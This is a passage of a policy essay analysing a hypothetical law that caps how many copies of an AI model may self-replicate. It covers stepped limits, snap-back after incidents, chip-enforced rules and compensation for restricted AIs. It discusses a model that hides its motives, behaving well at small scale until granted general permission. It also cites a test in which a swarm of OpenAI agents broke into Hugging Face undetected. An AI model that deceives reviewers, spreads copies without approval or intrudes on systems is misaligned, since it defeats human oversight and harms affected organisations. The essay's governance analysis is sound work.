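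The steps add less evidence than they seem to. If each copy takes 1,000 consequential actions a day, ten copies take 900,000 in 90 days. If none of these goes wrong, the failure rate is probably below one in 300,000. At the next step, 1,000 copies take a million actions a day, so there could still be three failures a day. Another 90 days without a failure lowers the bound to one in 30 million. If general permission then led to a million copies, there could still be 33 failures a day. To rule out more than one a day, the model would have to run at 1,000 copies for over eight years without a failure.

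A smoother schedule would help. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator facing a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by waiting. It finds that a cap on the technology's growth rate, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best guarantee under the worst-case learning process. In the example, the cap stays fixed for 90 days and then rises a hundredfold overnight. A cap that doubled every 13 or 14 days would reach the same level in the same time, and a fault that appeared at 80 copies would show up before there were 1,000.

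Neither schedule deals with a model that is hiding its motives. Such a model could learn the terms of the law, behave well at 10 copies and at 1,000, and misbehave once it had general permission. The law would then have lifted the limit by mistake, and a longer second step would only delay this. The law should change the general permission instead. It could cover any number of copies on the operator's own machines, while a copy on anyone else's machine would still need a human's approval. The hospitals would lose very little from this change.

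The scheme has another fault if the reviewers clear a model late. A model cleared on 1 September 2029 reaches 1,000 copies on 30 November, and the whole law lapses 32 days later. That model, and every model the reviewers never examined, may then have any number of copies, with no register and no snap-back. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to end on a fixed date can spend the preceding months preparing, so several companies might scale up in the same week. The stepped limits should therefore continue after the law lapses, with every uncleared model starting at ten copies on 1 January 2030 and moving up on the same timetable. The limit would still be temporary, because it would end after 180 days with no vote required.

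### The experts disagree

By July 2029 the reviewers have examined a second model, and they split five to four in favour of clearing it. Clearance requires seven votes, so every copy of the model still needs approval. In November parliament renews the law by 55 votes to 45. Two years later the reviewers split five to four again, and the same 55 members vote for renewal. Renewal now requires 60 votes, so the law lapses on 1 January 2032.

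Nobody has changed their mind, and no test result has changed. With 65 steady supporters the law would have lasted until 2034, and with 75 until 2036. The law restricted a safe model for four years if the five reviewers were right, and its lapse released a dangerous one if the four were right. Because the lapse covers everything, it also released any models that all nine reviewers considered unsafe.

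The rising majorities cause the wrong ending, which can be fixed by letting the threshold rise only after seven reviewers have reported that the danger is falling. The drawback is that a bare majority in parliament could then renew the law indefinitely while the reviewers stayed split. Letting five votes open the ten-copy step on the operator's own machines might help resolve the split. People who disagree about whether a model is aligned may agree that ten contained copies of it can do little harm, and 90 days of use would give them new evidence to discuss. That evidence probably wouldn't persuade a reviewer who thinks the model is concealing its motives, and that reviewer might be right.

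### Nobody staffs the review body

If the minister responsible for the law never appoints the nine reviewers, no model can receive a finding, so the limit applies to all models until the end of 2029, including any that would have passed in the first year. Parliament also gets no report in July, so it has to vote on renewal without evidence.

Under the example law, either side can gain from leaving a department unstaffed. A minister who dislikes the limit can tell parliament that nobody has shown it is needed, and let it lapse without any model having been tested. A minister who likes it can ask for renewal as a precaution, and if 51 members agree, no developer can earn a release for another two years. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, only supporters of a limit could gain this way.

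The drafters relied on a deadline, but officials often miss deadlines. American federal agencies missed more than half of the deadlines that Congress set them between 1995 and 2014. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from aircraft certification, argues that a governance document should state which events make it out of date, the interval after which someone must re-examine it even if none of those events occurs, and who must start the re-examination. It finds no current AI instrument that states all three. The example law specifies the events and the interval, but it relies on one minister to start the re-examination and provides no substitute if the minister does nothing.

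The drafters could let the chief justice appoint the reviewers if the minister has not done so by 1 April 2028. A fee on developers could pay for their work, so that the minister cannot appoint nine people but leave them without a budget. If a report is still missing, the law could postpone the expiry date once, by six months, while developers take their models to a court-approved laboratory. The minister could still obstruct the laboratory, but only publicly and in opposition to a judge.

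### An incident in the last week

In November 2029 parliament decides not to renew the law, partly because the reviewers' July report was encouraging. On 26 December a delivery company finds copies of the hospital model on its servers, where nobody agreed to run them. The snap-back should require human approval for new copies until 24 February, but it is part of the law that lapses on 1 January, so the limit returns for only six days.

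If the company had found the copies on 3 January, there would have been nothing to restore. Late discovery is quite likely. When a swarm of more than 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did not notice what they were doing until one of the targets began tracking the attack, according to The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. The agents were running in OpenAI's own test, so the episode is evidence about detection, not self-replication. Still, the example law's second step would permit a swarm almost that large. The snap-back should run its full 60 days whatever happens to the rest of the law, and remain available for perhaps a year after the law has lapsed.

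The definition of an incident matters as much as the dates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill that would let the government block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion of damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An independent evaluator would have to report such a danger within 72 hours, and a federal judge would decide. That threshold would be far too high for a snap-back, because by the time copies have done $1 billion of damage, they have probably spread too far to recall. The example law acts on a single stray copy, so it will sometimes react to trivial cases, such as a copy left running on a contractor's laptop. This is tolerable because the restriction is mild and ends after 60 days. A judge's confirmation would be worth adding, with the limit in force while the judge considers the evidence.

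After 60 days the model returns to unlimited copying even if nobody has found out what went wrong. A fixed period is useful only if somebody uses the time. Anthropic has just adopted the nearest real parallel, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported on 30 November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the essay setting out this plan. The wait ends automatically, whatever the company learns in the meantime. Häggström's (2026) *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models separate the take-off of self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would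 total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about a year to a year and a half.

The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic has delayed initial training of its next model from November to at least January, and will extend the delay if its safety progress is unsatisfactory. This conditional delay is closer to what the example needs. After 60 days, the model should return one step lower, at 1,000 copies, and the reviewers should be allowed to withdraw their finding if they publish a reason. The 60-day limit would then still stop a minister from turning one stray copy into a permanent ban.

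Someone who wanted the limit back could plant a copy. Finke saw this danger in incident-based conditions. Six staged incidents a year would keep the snap-back in force for 360 days out of 365. The judge should therefore have to find that the model started the copy by itself.

This scheme assumes that the state can still find the copies and stop new ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI later, even if they choose not to now. Under the plan it considers, all but small clusters of AI chips would sit in monitored data centres. If catastrophically dangerous models existed, governments would also have to monitor any small clusters that could run them. A country that had let the hospital model spread to private computers could not enforce the snap-back. This is another reason to limit the general permission to operators' own machines.

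### Limits that the chips enforce

Governments could also build a copying limit into chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an extra processor that checks and enforces rules about what the chip may compute. Its appendix includes a ratchet design, under which the rules can only become more permissive. (Higgs's ratchet runs in the opposite direction, towards more government power.) The simplest way to build the chip ratchet is to make updates optional, because users will then install only those that give them more freedom.

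In the example country, each new chip would leave the factory with a rule that an AI may start another instance only when a human's cryptographic key authorises it. Once the reviewers cleared a model, the government would issue an update allowing ten copies, then another allowing 1,000. A later government could not revoke these permissions with a stricter update, because users would decline it. Chip owners would not have to worry that a future minister might impose an arbitrary or abusive rule on them.

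Aarne and Petrie are doubtful about the design in most circumstances. They think regulators would usually want to start with loose rules and tighten them if evidence of a danger appeared, which a ratchet prevents. A ratchet also prevents anyone from forcing users to install a patch when the original rules turn out to have a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie can imagine it being justified after a major incident that convinced everyone the risks were real but left their extent very uncertain. Governments might then ban all large computations on the new chips and add exceptions as they learned which were safe. Even so, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the threshold dangerous, and almost all of the world's existing chips would lack the restrictions when the scheme began.

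For a copying limit, the ratchet conflicts with the snap-back because if rules can only loosen, an incident cannot restore a limit. A mistaken finding about one model also becomes permanent on every chip that has installed the update. Drafters could put the 60-day suspension into the original rules, before the ratchet starts, and keep it in every later update, but they would have to define an incident correctly the first time. Aarne and Petrie describe a partial workaround for controls on how people run advanced models. Developers' chips could refuse to send such a model to any chip that cannot prove it has the later controls. A newly released model would then reach only chips with an up-to-date snap-back, but older models would remain on the chips that already had them.

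I would not add a ratchet to the example law. A ratchet makes the promise to lift the limit almost impossible to break, but only by removing the means of correcting an error. The steps and the snap-back are there to allow such corrections.

### Repaying restricted AIs

If the law restricts a safe model for too long, and the model has interests, the later compensation that Bostrom and Shulman propose could repair some of the harm. They think aligned AIs may also be owed something for the great benefits they bring to others.

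To make later payment possible, developers in the example would have to securely store the weights and records of any model the limit had restricted, even after they stopped selling it. This would cost little apart from security, which would be a larger expense because thieves might want the files of a misaligned model most of all. The government might also pay into a fund each year, which trustees would spend on the preserved systems once reviewers judged it safe to run them.

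It is hard to say what the trustees should buy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human. A model that had wanted copies might get computing time to run them, while one that had never cared about copying would be owed little for this restriction. The copies that the limit prevented cannot be repaid, because they never existed. Compensation can address the original system's frustrated interest, but it cannot recover the value of the lives the copies might have had.

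A promise of repayment could also make officials careless. If a minister can tell critics that the AIs will be repaid in 2040, renewing the limit in 2029 feels less serious. Annual payments from the ministry's own budget would counter this by giving the ministry a reason each year to ask whether it still needed the limit.

### Making the promise costly to break

Parliament can write an expiry date into a law and remove it a year later, so a developer has to decide whether to believe the date. Suppose testing a model thoroughly enough to clear it would cost 10 million dollars, and permission for it to self-replicate would be worth 40 million to the developer. The developer should pay for the tests only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the government will honour the result. If developers don't believe the promise, they won't run the tests, and the limit will continue for lack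 of evidence.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a credible commitment as one that others believe will be kept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) covers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to overrun them, and it describes two kinds of mechanism. Costly signals use costs to reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives. Foreclosure guarantees make the promise difficult or impossible to break. A hardware ratchet is a foreclosure guarantee, and a fund that a government pays into while it keeps a limit is closer to a costly signal.

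Without either mechanism, promises change easily. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous models, and in 2023 the company promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under third-level protections without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded the 2023 policy, and that it had defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level. The reply may be fair, but the policy was voluntary, so the company could change its promise without paying anyone.

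Plans for AI treaties put the burden on states that want to end a limit early, rather than on those that want to keep it after the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI afterwards. They also mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew.

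The AIs are the least able to hold a government to its word. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that many existing ways of making commitments rely on things like legal contracts and public announcements. These are of little use to AIs, which can neither sue nor vote.

The lifting steps in the example are automatic once seven reviewers agree, so a government that wanted to break its promise would probably delay the reviewers. The law could therefore require an answer to each application within six months and charge the ministry for each day the answer is late, with half the money going to the developer and half to the fund for restricted AIs. The ministry would pay nothing for a refusal that gave reasons. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that binding commitments can also prevent people from changing course when the stakes are high, and a ministry that had to pay for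 every refusal might clear a dangerous model to save money.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) observes that the value of a deposit or insurance policy depends on which events it covers, what evidence establishes a claim, and whether the money is there when somebody claims it. Such payments also compensate for a broken promise without preventing it. A rich government might just pay, and parliament could abolish the charge. But parliament would have to do so openly, and developers could take that into account when judging later promises.

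### Whether an automatic end is reckless

The strongest objection to the example law applies even if every term works as written. A limit on something that could spread too far to be recalled should not end because a date has passed and 49 members voted for renewal when it needed 51. A country can lift a needless limit the next year, but if it wrongly ends a limit on self-replication, it may be unable to undo the spread of copies that follows.

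Whether an automatic end is defensible depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. In the illustrative numbers from the model of renewal, lifting the limit in a dangerous year carries a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 1,000 units, and keeping it loses society 5 units a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a renewal fails by accident in such a year, perhaps because of a quarrel over an appointment. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 5 units, the same as the loss from keeping a needless limit for one year. On those numbers an automatic end is defensible. If the harm is 1,000,000 units, the expected harm rises to 5,000 units, and the chance of harm would have to fall from one in ten to one in 10,000 to bring it back to 5.

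An expiry date can tighten restrictions instead of lifting them. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose rules last for a limited time, such as three months. If the major states that approve updates cannot agree on new rules, the chips lock down or fall back to a more restrictive baseline, which forces the states to decide. The design can also let some fraction of the states extend the old rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that one state could refuse to sign an update to extract concessions, or because it had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips and wanted everyone else's to stop working.

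A copying law could use the same approach. If parliament had not voted by 1 January 2030, the ban would stay in force on machines outside the operator's control. On the operator's own machines, where someone can still switch the copies off, the ban would become a limit of ten copies. If the law had given inspectors the power to search private premises without a warrant, that power would end, since parliament can restore it in a week.

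However, the reply is weaker for self-replication than for chips. A lockdown of the world's AI chips would hurt every government and company that used them, so they would hurry to agree. A ban on self-replication that continues after 1 January would hurt almost nobody who can pressure parliament. Members could miss the date, find that nothing had happened, and miss it again two years later, which would make the expiry date no better than a review clause.

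Parliament needs some other reason not to put off the vote. The daily charge could apply to parliament's failure to vote as well as to the reviewers' silence. Alternatively, parliament's standing rules could put the renewal motion first on the agenda of every sitting until members had voted on it. That would take up time that members value, without tying the ban to the budget or any other bill. Members could still renew the ban each time without much thought, as Ireland's parliament has done with its anti-terrorism law. No procedure can prevent that, but the vote would at least be recorded under their names.

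Amodei (2026) raises a different objection to strict limits, which also bears on the cautious default. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he calls for speed limits instead. This argument is weaker against a ban on self-replication, since a company under the example law can order as many copies as it likes. It would become stronger if a rival country gained a real advantage from AI systems that copied themselves without waiting for a human, for example in defending computer networks against a fast attack. Parliament might then have to end the ban before seven reviewers were satisfied, and it should be able to do so by an open vote, knowing the reviewers' doubts.
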